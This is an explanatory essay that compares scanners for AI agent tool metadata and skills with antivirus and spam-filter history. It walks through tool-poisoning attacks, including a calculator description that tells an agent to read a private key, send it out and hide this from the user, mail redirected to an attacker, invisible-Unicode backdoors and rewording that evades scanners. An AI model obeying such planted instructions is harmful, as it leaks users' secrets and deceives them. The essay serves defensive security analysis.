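# Antivirus and spam-filter arms races as precedents for scanning agent tool metadata

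## Tool metadata scanners and the two older contests they resemble

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, sending mail or querying a database. It selects actions from a list of tools, and its only information about each tool is the tool metadata, a short text containing the tool's name, description and notes on its parameters. This text becomes part of the model's input, so an attacker who writes it can plant instructions for the model. Since April 2025, security companies have published scanners that inspect tool metadata for such instructions and return a verdict such as benign, suspicious or malicious.

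Antivirus programs, which have scanned files since the late 1980s, and spam filters, which have scanned email since the 1990s, do work comparable to that of tool metadata scanners. In both fields, attackers changed their methods each time detection improved. Whether tool metadata scanning follows the same pattern depends on whether the conditions that led to it in those fields also apply here.

### How a tool description reaches the model

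Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) distinguishes the host, the application the user works in, from the servers that offer tools. A client inside the host connects it to the servers and asks each server for its tool list. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a name, a description and an input schema for every tool. The first version listed the same three fields (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The schema names the tool's parameters and can describe each one. For instance, a weather tool might have one sentence on its purpose and a note that the location parameter takes a city name or postal code.

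The client then adds this text to the model's context, the running text from which the model generates its next output. *Jumping the line*, a post by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, points out that the descriptions enter the context as soon as the client connects, before there is any tool call for the user to approve. In the consultancy's tests, several clients, including Claude Desktop, followed an instruction in one tool's description while using other tools.

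A language model is prone to this because the user's request, the operator's rules and the tool descriptions all reach it as text in one context. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in a post on tool annotations that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in other content. Willison (2025) wrote in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that models trust anyone who can send them convincing text. Tool descriptions make the problem harder than web pages do because they are supposed to steer the model, and a model that ignored them could not use tools. For example, the protocol's guidance advises developers to state in a tool's description how long stored data will last, so that the model can take this into account.

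### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means planting instructions in a tool's metadata so that the agent acts against its user. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent-security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025 with a calculator as its example.

The calculator adds two numbers, but it also takes a third parameter, a free-text note that addition doesn't need. Its description begins with a line about adding, then instructs the model to read a configuration file and a private login key on the user's machine and pass their contents as the note. The description falsely claims that the tool will fail otherwise, and it tells the model to explain the arithmetic to the user at length without mentioning the files.

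Invariant Labs connected the tool to Cursor, a coding agent, and the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary, and even its expanded view left out the stolen key. The calculator's code only returned the sum, so an analyst who examined just that function would have found nothing malicious.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran a poisoned calculator tool alongside a trusted mail server. The calculator's description contained a false rule about the mail tool, and the agent sent every message to the attacker's address even though the user had named another recipient. The agent did not need to call the calculator for the attack to work.

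Both experiments come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and both used a single client. They show that the attack works, but not how often. TechRadar's *'The agent itself has become its own entity to secure'* reports a larger test, cited by the antivirus firm Bitdefender, in which 20 agents faced more than 1,300 attempts at tool poisoning. The attempts succeeded 36.5% of the time overall, and 72.8% against one of the models. These rates don't measure how many poisoned tools are in circulation.

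### Tool descriptions and agent skills

Most of the field data so far concern a different object, the agent skill, which is an installable bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a folder with one main file that begins with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Instructions follow in any form, and the folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. At startup, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). It reads a skill's full instructions when it activates the skill and opens the other files as needed.

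The text in a skill that loads at startup does the same job as a tool description, so findings about it carry over well, but findings about the rest of the skill carry over less well. A skill's purpose is to give instructions, often pages of them, so a scanner has far more legitimate commands to sort through. Ordinary malware analysis can also examine a skill's scripts, whereas a tool's code may run on a machine that no outside scanner can reach. A registry, the public catalogue from which users install skills or tools, can store a skill's files and check them before anyone downloads them, whereas a server sends a tool description whenever a client requests it.

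In data gathered between July and October 2026, the vendor Ox Security found prompt injection (text written so that a model takes it for an instruction) or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged and 26% of the skills it flagged, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Ox found code that runs on installation or import in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills. These percentages cover only what Ox had already flagged, and a server includes more than its tool descriptions, so the 22% is not the rate of poisoning among tool descriptions in general.

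### From input to verdict

A scan of tool metadata usually starts on the user's own machine. Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), and Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, search the agent's configuration files for MCP servers, connect to each one and retrieve the tool descriptions, much as an agent would. Connecting to a server on the same machine means starting it, and Snyk warns that a scan therefore executes whatever commands the configuration contains. The scanners run some checks locally, send the tool names and descriptions to each company's service for others, and report the findings to the user. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defenses, recommends MCP-Scan for checks before deployment.

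Cisco's MCP Scanner offers three kinds of check, which users can run together or separately. One applies pattern rules written in YARA, a notation that malware analysts use to describe suspicious text and byte sequences. Another gives the tool's definition to a language model to judge, and the third uses Cisco's own commercial service. Unlike the pattern rules, which match wording, the judge can respond to meaning, but it is itself a language model reading text that an attacker may have written.

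ClawHub, the skill registry for the agent OpenClaw, has sent its skills to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal since February 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill's files into one archive and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. If VirusTotal already has an analysis for that hash, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive, and a language model examines the instructions and scripts together. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw concedes that a skill that misleads an agent in plain language will not trigger a virus signature.

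### Malware detection and spam filtering

Malware is software that acts against the person whose computer runs it. A detector has to classify a file as malicious or harmless, preferably before the file runs. The Brain virus spread between IBM personal computers on floppy disks in 1986, and commercial antivirus programs followed within about a year. At first they relied on signature matching, which compares files with fixed patterns from known samples. Vendors later added hand-written rules, trained classifiers, test runs in isolation and judgments about a file's origin. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no such program can be right about every file. For any virus detector, one can write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the result is "harmless", so either result is wrong.

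Spam is unsolicited bulk email. It needs no malicious code, because the text alone can persuade someone to buy, click or reply. Mail operators first fought it with lists of known senders and hand-written rules. Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) popularized filters that learn from a user's mail. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in the user's spam and in their wanted mail, then combines those frequencies into a probability that a new message is spam, and spammers responded by changing the words they used.

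| Date | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Spam | A marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation sends an advertisement to several hundred users of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet |
| 1986 | Malware | The Brain virus spreads on IBM personal computers |
| 1987 | Malware | Companies begin to sell antivirus programs |
| 1990 | Malware | The first known polymorphic virus appears, with a different form in each copy |
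| 1997 | Spam | Paul Vixie launches a shared blacklist of spam sources |
| 2002 | Spam | Graham publishes *A Plan for Spam* |
| November 2024 | Tools | Anthropic releases MCP |
| 1 April 2025 | Tools | Invariant Labs describes tool poisoning |
| 11 April 2025 | Tools | Invariant Labs launches MCP-Scan |
| 18 December 2025 | Skills | Anthropic publishes the skill format as an open standard |
| February 2026 | Skills | ClawHub begins to scan its skills with VirusTotal |

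A poisoned tool resembles malware in that it is installed and acts with the user's permissions, and spam in that it works through wording. People see the spam that gets through, and their reports give the filter fresh examples to train on. Few people ever see a tool description, so a filter for poisoned tools can't rely on user reports in the same way. Developers built antivirus programs and spam filters in response to attacks already in circulation, while Invariant Labs built its scanner around attacks that its own researchers had just demonstrated.

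### Counting a scanner's errors

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tools in a registry are poisoned, and a scanner flags 30 tools, including 8 of the poisoned ones. Its recall, the share of malicious items that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, is 8 out of 30, or 27%. The other 22 flagged tools are harmless, which makes them false positives. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the scanner flags, is 22 out of 990, or 2.2%.

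Precision depends on how common attacks are. If a scanner has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and a share *p* of the items it scans are malicious, its precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A scanner with 97% precision on a test set in which half the tools are poisoned can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a registry where poisoned tools are rare.

Published detection rates also depend on which samples are counted. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports that its tool detected 367 of 491 tool-poisoning samples, a recall of 74.7%. The paper also gives a detection rate of 100%, but that figure covers only samples containing the indicators the tool checks for.

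*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a weaker result from running Cisco's scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions. Recall was 15.9% and the false-positive rate was 16.3%. The scanner therefore flagged about the same share of harmless sessions as tampered ones, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a session had been tampered with. The test was hard for the scanner because the researchers used only its pattern rules, without its language-model judge. Also, in some sessions the tampering was in the server's code, where a scan of tool descriptions could not find it.

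Adding a model that reads for meaning does not remove the false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in server code, found that Cisco's judge labeled legitimately powerful tools unsafe because it relied on their descriptions and did not examine the code. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), a general-purpose prompt-injection detector flagged every benign tool description it received. The paper attributes this to text in ordinary descriptions that reads like instructions.

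### Four causes to check

A pattern from the history of malware or spam should recur for tool metadata if its cause is also present there, but resemblance alone gives little reason to expect it. Four causes account for much of that history.

A detector that recognizes attacks by their appearance falls behind if attackers can easily change that appearance and keep the effect. Tool metadata is ordinary language, which anyone can paraphrase, and the *Kernel-Level Evidence* study lists paraphrased instructions among the things its scanner missed. Rewording may make an attack less effective, though. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, two kinds of attack that went almost entirely undetected were not the ones that most often succeeded against agents. A third kind still got past four detectors.

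Attackers also gain if they can test against the detector, because they can discard every variant it catches before any reach a victim. How easily they can do this depends on the product. Cisco publishes its scanner as open source, so an attacker can run the pattern rules in private, and ClawHub links each skill's page to the full VirusTotal report. But Snyk treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible.

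Defenders also have to limit false positives. A mail provider that blocks wanted messages soon loses customers, so it sets its filter to let doubtful messages through, and attackers try to make their messages look no worse than doubtful. ClawHub seems to make the same compromise by keeping suspicious skills available with a warning. OpenClaw told publishers to expect some false positives and gave them an address for complaints.

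The last cause is profit at scale. Attackers keep rewriting and testing only if they can profit from the same work many times. Spam was profitable even at minute response rates because sending an extra message cost almost nothing. A poisoned tool in a popular registry could reach many agents, each with access to its user's files and accounts, but a count of flagged servers is not evidence of how much anyone earned from them.

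One weakness of the test is that the target can also change. A processor executes a virus as readily today as it did in 1986, but developers can train a language model to resist planted instructions, and a host application can withhold the permissions those instructions need. If such measures worked well enough, tool poisoning could no longer be worthwhile for attackers, even if they could still easily paraphrase their instructions and test them against scanners.

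## Signatures, and attacks that change form to escape them

A signature can be a hash of a whole file, a string of bytes from a virus, or a phrase from a poisoned tool description. The first antivirus programs did little more than search files for such strings. This worked for a time because early viruses attached an identical copy of themselves to each program they infected, so a string from one sample matched every other copy (Nachenberg, *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, 1997).

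Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, adds that scanners soon stopped reading whole files. Almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes, and most sat at the beginning or end of the infected program, so a scanner could find the vast majority by searching less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners traced where a program's first instructions led and searched only there, because a virus that took control at the start was sure to run. An instruction planted in a tool description could be anywhere in the text, since the model reads all of it. But descriptions are usually short, so a scanner can search them in full with little computation.

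### How analysts chose the bytes

At first, experts chose signatures by hand. As Kephart describes in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, an expert translated the virus into readable instructions, worked out how it attached itself to other programs, and picked a run of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that every copy would contain and legitimate software probably would not. This could take hours or days per virus, and two or three new viruses appeared daily. Even the best experts sometimes picked strings that also occurred in legitimate programs.

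In 1994, Kephart and William Arnold of IBM published a statistical method for choosing signatures automatically. Kephart's patent *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, which IBM first filed in 1993, sets out the steps. The analyst lets the virus infect several decoy programs on an isolated machine. Software then compares the copies and discards every byte that differs between them. It keeps machine instructions but discards data, such as numbers and text strings, because people who modify a virus to escape scanners can easily change its data. Every remaining run of a chosen length, typically 12 to 36 bytes, becomes a candidate signature. This method would find no candidates in a tool description, which consists entirely of text.

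For each candidate, the method estimates how likely the string is to occur by chance in an ordinary program. Searching a collection of programs for the whole string isn't enough, because a string that is absent from the collection could still turn up in the next program someone writes. Kephart therefore counts much shorter runs of bytes, which occur often enough to give reliable frequencies, and combines them. For a run of bytes B₁ to Bₙ, the estimate is

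*p*(B₁…Bₙ) ≈ *p*(B₁…Bₙ₋₁) × *p*(B₂…Bₙ) / *p*(B₂…Bₙ₋₁)

For three bytes A, B and C, this gives *p*(AB) × *p*(BC) / *p*(B). The formula assumes that the likelihood of C depends on B but not on A. Applying it repeatedly gives an estimate for a string of any length.

A candidate becomes a signature only if its estimated probability falls below a threshold. Kephart sets the threshold by testing it on programs that weren't used to make the estimates. Far fewer than 1% of the strings that pass should appear in those programs. The threshold must also let enough strings pass, perhaps 5% to 25% of the harmless-looking ones, for every virus to have at least one signature.

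Kephart found that this procedure was stricter than necessary. Virus writers tended to work in assembly language, which is close to machine code, while most commercial software was written in high-level languages, so virus code already looked unusual. A poisoned tool description doesn't stand out in this way, because honest developers also write their descriptions in ordinary English.

### Chance matches in code and in English

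A byte has 256 possible values. If all were equally likely, the probability of a given 16-byte string matching at any one position would be 1 in 256¹⁶. Real code is more repetitive, but even if each byte had only 16 likely values given the preceding bytes, the probability would still be tiny, at 1 in 16¹⁶.

The phrase "before using this tool" is longer than the byte string, at 22 characters, but writers of documentation have far fewer plausible choices at each step. If one word in 500 in honest tool descriptions is "before", "using" follows it one time in 10, "this" follows "using" one time in 4, and "tool" follows "this" half the time, then the phrase begins at one word in 40,000. The table applies these illustrative frequencies to 10 billion bytes of harmless software and to 10,000 harmless tool descriptions of 100 words each.

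| Pattern | Chance of a match at one position | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes, all values equally likely | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 16 bytes, 16 likely values for each | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| "before using this tool" | 1 in 40,000 | 25 |

If 10 of the descriptions in such a registry were poisoned and all 10 contained the phrase, a scanner that searched for it would flag 35 items, 25 of them harmless. Searching for a full 20-word sentence would avoid these false positives, because the sentence would almost never recur by accident, but an attacker could escape detection by changing one word. In early viruses, 16 bytes were both rare in legitimate programs and present in every copy, but no length of English text has both properties if the attacker rewrites each copy.

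Accepting near matches helps with machine code. Kephart's method can let a few bytes differ, and it estimates the added risk by summing the probabilities for every possible position of the mismatches. With 16 likely values per byte, allowing any two of the 16 bytes to differ makes an accidental match about 30,000 times as likely, but the expected number of matches in 10 billion bytes is still only about 1/60,000. The English phrase can't be loosened this way, because a pattern that required only "before" and "this", with any word after each, would match a great deal of ordinary prose.

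### Encrypted viruses

Virus writers first escaped signatures by encrypting the virus body, the part that did the copying and any damage. An encrypted virus used a different key for each infection, so its body looked different in every file. For example, shifting each letter of TOOL forward by one place gives UPPM, and shifting by two gives VQQN. The two results share no letters, but both can be turned back into the same word. A short routine, the decryptor, restored the body when the program ran.

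The decryptor could not be encrypted because the processor had to execute it first. It was also the same in every copy, so defenders took their signatures from it. According to Nachenberg, most decryptors contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, which was usually enough for a signature. But signatures this short produced more false positives and sometimes caused scanners to misidentify one virus as another.

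Scanners began to check doubtful matches by trying to break the encryption. Many viruses used simple ciphers, so a scanner could try the common ones on the suspect bytes and look for a known virus body, which stayed the same beneath the encryption. Antivirus researchers called this x-raying.

### The 1260 virus and the Mutation Engine

In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote the virus 1260 by adding a cipher and a randomized decryption routine to the Vienna virus, whose code Ralf Burger had published. This made 1260 polymorphic, meaning that each copy looked different but did the same thing. Whale, another virus from 1990, chose from a few dozen ready-made decryptors, so a scanner could still detect it by storing a signature for each one. This method didn't work against viruses like 1260, which built a new decryptor for every infection and so had too many forms to list.

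A virus writer who used the name Dark Avenger then released the Mutation Engine, a module that other people could attach to their own viruses. A mutation engine writes a new decryptor each time the virus spreads, using different instructions to produce the same result. Nachenberg reports that some engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors. Writing an engine took weeks or months, but other virus writers could then use it without knowing how to build their own.

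The patterns in the engine's output stayed constant, and so did the virus body under the encryption. Antivirus companies wrote a detection program for each engine. The program checked whether a file's first instructions resembled that engine's output. Writing one was slow work for a trained analyst, and running it slowed the scanner. It also produced false positives, because a decryptor from a good engine could look much like part of a legitimate program.

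Chaumette, Ly and Tabary later extracted signatures from the engine itself in *Automated Extraction of Polymorphic Virus Signatures using Abstract Interpretation*. Their method analyzes the engine's code and derives a grammar, a set of rules that describes the decryptors the engine can write. They report no missed copies and very few false positives for the class of polymorphic viruses it covers. The method depends on having the engine, which an analyst can get from a single sample because a polymorphic virus carries its engine with it.

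### Letting the virus decrypt itself

In the mid-1990s, several companies added emulation, a more general defense, to their scanners. An emulator is a program that imitates a processor and its memory. The scanner runs a suspect file in the emulator, where it can't harm the real computer. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, its decryptor decrypts the virus body in the emulated memory. The scanner periodically searches the changed parts of that memory for ordinary signatures.

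Nachenberg calls this generic decryption and points out that the virus does the decryption for the scanner. The number of possible decryptors no longer matters, because every working decryptor must produce the same virus body. The longer signature from that body also identifies the exact virus with little risk of error. An analyst could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

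The scanner still has to decide when to stop emulating a file, because most files are harmless and will never reveal a virus body. Nachenberg estimates that emulating each file for five minutes would expose almost every polymorphic virus, but users would not put up with the delay. Stopping after the first few instructions would miss viruses whose decryptors begin with instructions that do nothing.

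An emulator can also differ from the machine it imitates. Nachenberg gives the example of a virus written for the 80286, an older Intel processor, which might not decrypt itself in an emulator of the later 80486. Imitating 20 kinds of processor for every file would take far too long. He recommends going back to special detection programs for such viruses, which is practical only while these viruses are few.

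### Metamorphic code and packers

Emulation worked against polymorphic viruses because their decrypted body was the same in every copy. Metamorphic viruses also rewrite the body with each infection, for example by replacing instructions with equivalents, rearranging blocks of code or inserting instructions that have no effect. Because the body changes, they don't need encryption, and an emulator may never find a stretch of memory that is the same in two copies.

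A virus's effect stays the same when its code changes form, so defenders looked for features closer to that effect. Some researchers built signatures from a virus's actions while it ran. Others compared groups of instructions without regard to their order, so rearranging the code did less to prevent detection. These features are less exact than a string from a virus body, since legitimate programs also open files and connect to networks. But they made evasion harder for virus writers, because a metamorphic engine must rewrite a complete program and leave it working every time.

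Packers made it much easier for attackers to change a file. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and attaches a small routine that restores it at startup. Legitimate developers use packers to make software smaller or harder to copy. An attacker can put old malware through a new packer, or the same packer with different settings, without editing the malware. The original program still appears in memory once it has unpacked, so defenders learned to recognize common packers, reverse them and match signatures against the program inside. Some products also treated any unusual packer as suspicious, which could flag legitimate software.

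Microsoft counted 97,924 malware variants in the first half of 2006, more than 22 an hour, and most were probably modifications of existing programs. Antivirus companies could not analyze so many by hand, so they automated signature production. They kept using signatures because matching a string is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, and they used other methods to catch malware that no signature matched.

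### What Cohen's proof allows

Cohen (1987), in the paper that defined the computer virus as a security problem, proved that a perfect scanner, which might have ended this sequence, is impossible.

The proof applies to a detector that must be right about every program. A scanner can still find every exact copy of a known virus. A detector can also make errors in only one direction. For example, a computer that runs only programs on an approved list will stop every new virus but also block every new legitimate program. Another detector might return "unknown" for the hard cases, or be right about nearly all the programs that people encounter. Antivirus companies have always sold detectors that make some errors.

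Cohen's theorem, as he stated it, does not cover tool descriptions. It concerns programs that may run forever, whereas a language model takes a limited amount of text and computes each piece of output in a finite number of steps. Anyone can find out how a particular model responds to a particular description and user request by running it, several times if its output is partly random. But nobody can test every possible request with every other text that might be in the context, so a scanner for tool metadata will also make errors, though for a more practical reason.

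### Disguised text in spam

Spammers hid words much as virus writers hid code. When filters listed words common in spam, spammers misspelled them. A person still recognizes a drug's name with a digit in place of a letter or dots between the letters, but a filter that lists only the correct spelling misses it. If each letter of a six-letter name has ten recognizable forms, the name has a million spellings. Developers responded with normalization, which converts text to a standard form before matching. It replaces look-alike characters with the letters they resemble and removes stray punctuation.

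Spammers hid words from filters by inserting invisible text or markup in the middle of them. Email can use HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which lets a sender include material that the mail program does not display. Filters reading the message source received fragments, while readers saw whole words on the screen. Filters improved by working out what the mail program would display and matching that.

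By about 2006, many spammers were putting their whole message in an image. A fixed signature for the image was of little use because the sender could change a few pixels in each copy. Filters added optical character recognition, which extracts text from an image, and then applied their usual tests to the words. Spammers responded by tilting the lines of text and adding speckled backgrounds, which hindered the software more than human readers. Character recognition also took far more computing time per message than searching for words.

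Despite these changes, the recipient still had to be able to read the advertisement. The visible message stayed constant for the same reason a decrypted virus body did, and filters recovered it in a comparable way. Filters could also treat the disguise as a sign of spam, since few honest senders put dots between the letters of a word.

### Hashes and language models at ClawHub

ClawHub looks up a skill at VirusTotal by its SHA-256 hash, the narrowest kind of signature. The hash is a 256-bit number that changes completely if one character of the skill changes, and two different skills will practically never have the same one. A match with a known malicious skill is therefore about as certain as a scanner's verdict can be, but the lookup catches only exact copies.

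The Hacker News cites a Bitdefender report that malicious skills often reappear as clones with slightly different names. Changing the name inside a bundle changes its hash, so an attacker can get a new hash with far less effort than a mutation engine required. The hash lookup mainly saves VirusTotal from analyzing identical bundles again. ClawHub also rescans all its active skills every day.

VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash to read skills with unknown hashes. The model starts with the skill's main file, then reads the scripts and other resources it refers to. It checks whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data, uses the network or contains instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behavior. VirusTotal wants a summary of what the skill does, regardless of its stated purpose. Rewording a skill changes its hash but can leave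 such a summary the same.

*The sorry state of skill distribution* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that by June 2026 ClawHub had a second scanner, which uses GPT-5.5 as its judge by default. The registry also accepted only certain file types and refused compiled programs and archives. That rule keeps packed programs out of the skill bundle, but a skill can still direct an agent to download one from elsewhere. Trail of Bits got an overtly malicious skill past both scanners on its first attempt, though one success does not show how often the scanners fail.

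### Instructions that reviewers cannot see

Skills can contain invisible text, as spam did, but with the roles of person and machine reversed. Spammers had to keep their message visible because their target was a person, while an attacker who targets a model benefits if people see nothing. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that most programs display as nothing. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates a backdoor written in these characters and hidden in a copy of a real skill from OpenAI. A person reading the file would not notice them, but some versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok are known to interpret them as instructions.

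Normalization works well against this disguise. A scanner can convert the invisible characters to ordinary letters before it applies its other checks, or just report their presence. Legitimate documentation rarely needs these characters, except for uses such as the flag emoji for Scotland, so finding them is stronger evidence of an attack than finding a suspicious English phrase.

VirusTotal has seen concealment outside such demonstrations. In October 2026 it published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, a sequel to an analysis of 35,878 agent skills. That figure is the number of skills analyzed, not the number found to hide anything.

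### Whether rewording is a kind of polymorphism

A reworded instruction can evade a scanner that matches fixed phrases, just as a polymorphic virus can evade one that matches fixed code. Defenders beat polymorphic viruses by removing the changing wrapper to expose the unchanging body inside. A paraphrase has no wrapper to remove because the new wording is the whole attack, so it more closely resembles metamorphic code, which rewrites the body itself. Virus writers adopted metamorphic code late and needed considerable skill to write it, whereas anyone with access to a language model can produce a hundred paraphrases in a few minutes.

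Chaumette and colleagues could derive their grammar because the virus contained its own mutation engine. Someone who rewrites tool descriptions with a language model publishes only the paraphrases, so analysts have no comparable engine to study.

But paraphrasing a malicious instruction is less dependable than mutating a virus. A working mutation engine produces a working virus every time, because a processor gets the same result from any correct decryptor. A language model may follow one wording and ignore another with the same meaning, so the attacker has to find out which wordings work. A polymorphic virus also changes form with each infection, whereas everyone who installs the same version of a skill from a registry receives the same files. Once someone has recognized that version as malicious, its hash identifies all of those installations.

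When an attacker has encoded text, for instance in invisible characters, a scanner can decode it and match the one definite text that results, much as x-raying recovered the body of an encrypted virus. Paraphrased versions of an attack have no such text to recover, because they share a request, such as to read a login key and send it to the server, but no particular words.

Some concrete details may still survive the rewriting. The poisoned calculator that Invariant Labs built had to tell the model which files to read and which parameter to put them in. Network worms, programs that spread through flaws in server software, also had parts they couldn't change. However much a worm varied its code, it needed certain bytes to trigger the flaw. Each of these strings could occur in legitimate traffic, so researchers combined several into one signature. A tool scanner could likewise look for descriptions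 that combine a reference to a login key, a parameter the tool doesn't need and an instruction to hide something from the user. These details are less reliable signs of an attack than a worm's bytes, because a model can often work out what a text refers to without an exact name.

A language model that summarizes the instructions in a tool description is the closest equivalent to an antivirus emulator. It can reduce many wordings to one statement, such as "sends the user's login key to the server". But it may interpret the text differently from the agent's own model, just as an emulator for one processor could fail on code for another. The statement is also less conclusive than the code an emulator recovered. That code was found in a known virus and almost nowhere else, while an honest deployment tool may have a good reason to read a login key.

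## Heuristic rules and the cost of false alarms

A heuristic is a hand-written rule that scores a suspicious feature without needing a known sample of the attack. For example, reading a login key proves little by itself, but a scanner can count it as partial evidence and look for more. Heuristics can therefore catch a new attack if it has enough of the features the rule writers expected.

### Adding up weak evidence

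SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, tests each message against hundreds of rules. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the scores of the matching rules and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, normally 5.0. The example below uses the scores that Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* lists for an installation without network lookups or a learned filter.

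| Feature of the message | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line entirely in capitals | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| Greeting "Dear Friend" | 0.811 | 1.860 |
| Mention of millions of dollars | 2.359 | 4.219 |
| Date 6 to 12 hours in the future | 1.680 | 5.899 |

A legitimate message could have any one of these features, and even the first three together leave the total below 5.0. Some rules subtract points. A message that has passed only through trusted mail servers loses 1.360, which would lower this one's total to 4.539.

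People write SpamAssassin's rules, but software sets most of the scores. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, version 2 used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of scores and keeps the variants that work best. Version 3 used a perceptron, a simple neural network that adjusts the scores to reduce errors on mail that people have already sorted. The rules for low prices and risk-free offers, which honest shops also advertise, scored zero, while a forged sign that a message came from Microsoft Outlook scores 3.360. Naming a painkiller adds 0.282 points, and disguising its spelling adds 2.960.

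The developers tuned these scores to flag about 1 legitimate message in 2,500 at the threshold of 5.0. Their documentation still calls that setting "quite aggressive" and advises internet providers to use 8.0 or 10.0, which would let the example message through. The reason, according to jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, is that for most people losing a wanted message is much more serious than receiving an unwanted one.

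A SpamAssassin threshold of 5.0 can produce very different error rates. Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* reproduces an early test in which the filter flagged 0.03% of legitimate messages and missed 2.47% of spam. Debian's *stats-set1*, a test file for version 4.0.2, lists those rates as 2.754% and 13.9%. The tests used different mail and rules, so they don't show a trend, but a provider can't assume that this threshold will keep false positives rare.

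### Heuristics for unknown viruses

Antivirus companies used heuristics to catch viruses they had no sample of. A virus has to find other programs and change them, so a scanner might add points to a file's suspicion score for code that searches a disk for programs, opens them for writing and alters their first instructions. The scanner could look for these features in the file itself or watch for them while running the file in an emulator. Disk utilities and installers do some of the same things, so they could trigger false alarms, and a virus that spreads in an unfamiliar way might score zero.

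Some heuristics treat disguised code as a sign of malware. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, tested the effect of disguise on VirusTotal, which runs each file through the detection engines of about 70 companies. They took two harmless programs, a sorting program and a text editor, and made 80 copies with tools that scramble code to make it hard to read. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one copy, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of the copies. The engines flagged almost none of 156 harmless, unscrambled programs. Many engines therefore seem to have treated scrambling itself as strong evidence of malware.

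### The McAfee update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine virus definition update, DAT 5958. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the update wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many of its background services, as the virus W32/Wecorl.a (US-CERT, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues*, 2010). McAfee's software blocked and quarantined the file, which made the computer shut down (Microsoft, *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*). Some machines restarted in a loop and others lost their network connection (Krebs on Security, 2010).

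Many companies distributed McAfee updates to all their computers from a central system. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* notes that this system appeared to spread the faulty file faster but could not repair the affected computers, because they were offline. McAfee's corrected file had to reach them some other way.

DShield calls the fault a bad signature, which is the most exact kind of rule that antivirus companies use. A heuristic matches a wider range of files, so it is more likely to match one that every computer needs. The damage also came from the automatic response. If McAfee's software had just displayed a warning, the mistake would have been only a nuisance.

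Antivirus companies seem to adjust their products to how much harm a false alarm would do. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 companies' desktop products with the same companies' engines on VirusTotal. The desktop product had higher precision for 26 of them, and the VirusTotal engine had higher recall for 25. A flag on a customer's computer can trigger a quarantine, while a flag on VirusTotal is one result among about 70, so a company can tolerate more false alarms there.

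A mistaken verdict on an agent skill does less harm than McAfee's did. A faulty rule could change the labels of thousands of skills at ClawHub's next daily rescan, but ClawHub could correct them centrally, and computers would still start without those skills. The lesser harm may be one reason skill scanners flag as much as they do.

### Precision when malicious items are rare

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's automated review labeled 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or about 1 in 330. If 1 in 300 skills in a registry of 30,000 were actually malicious, the registry would contain 100 malicious skills and 29,900 harmless ones. A scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the malicious skills and 1,495 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be about 6%, meaning that about 6% of its 1,585 flags would be correct.

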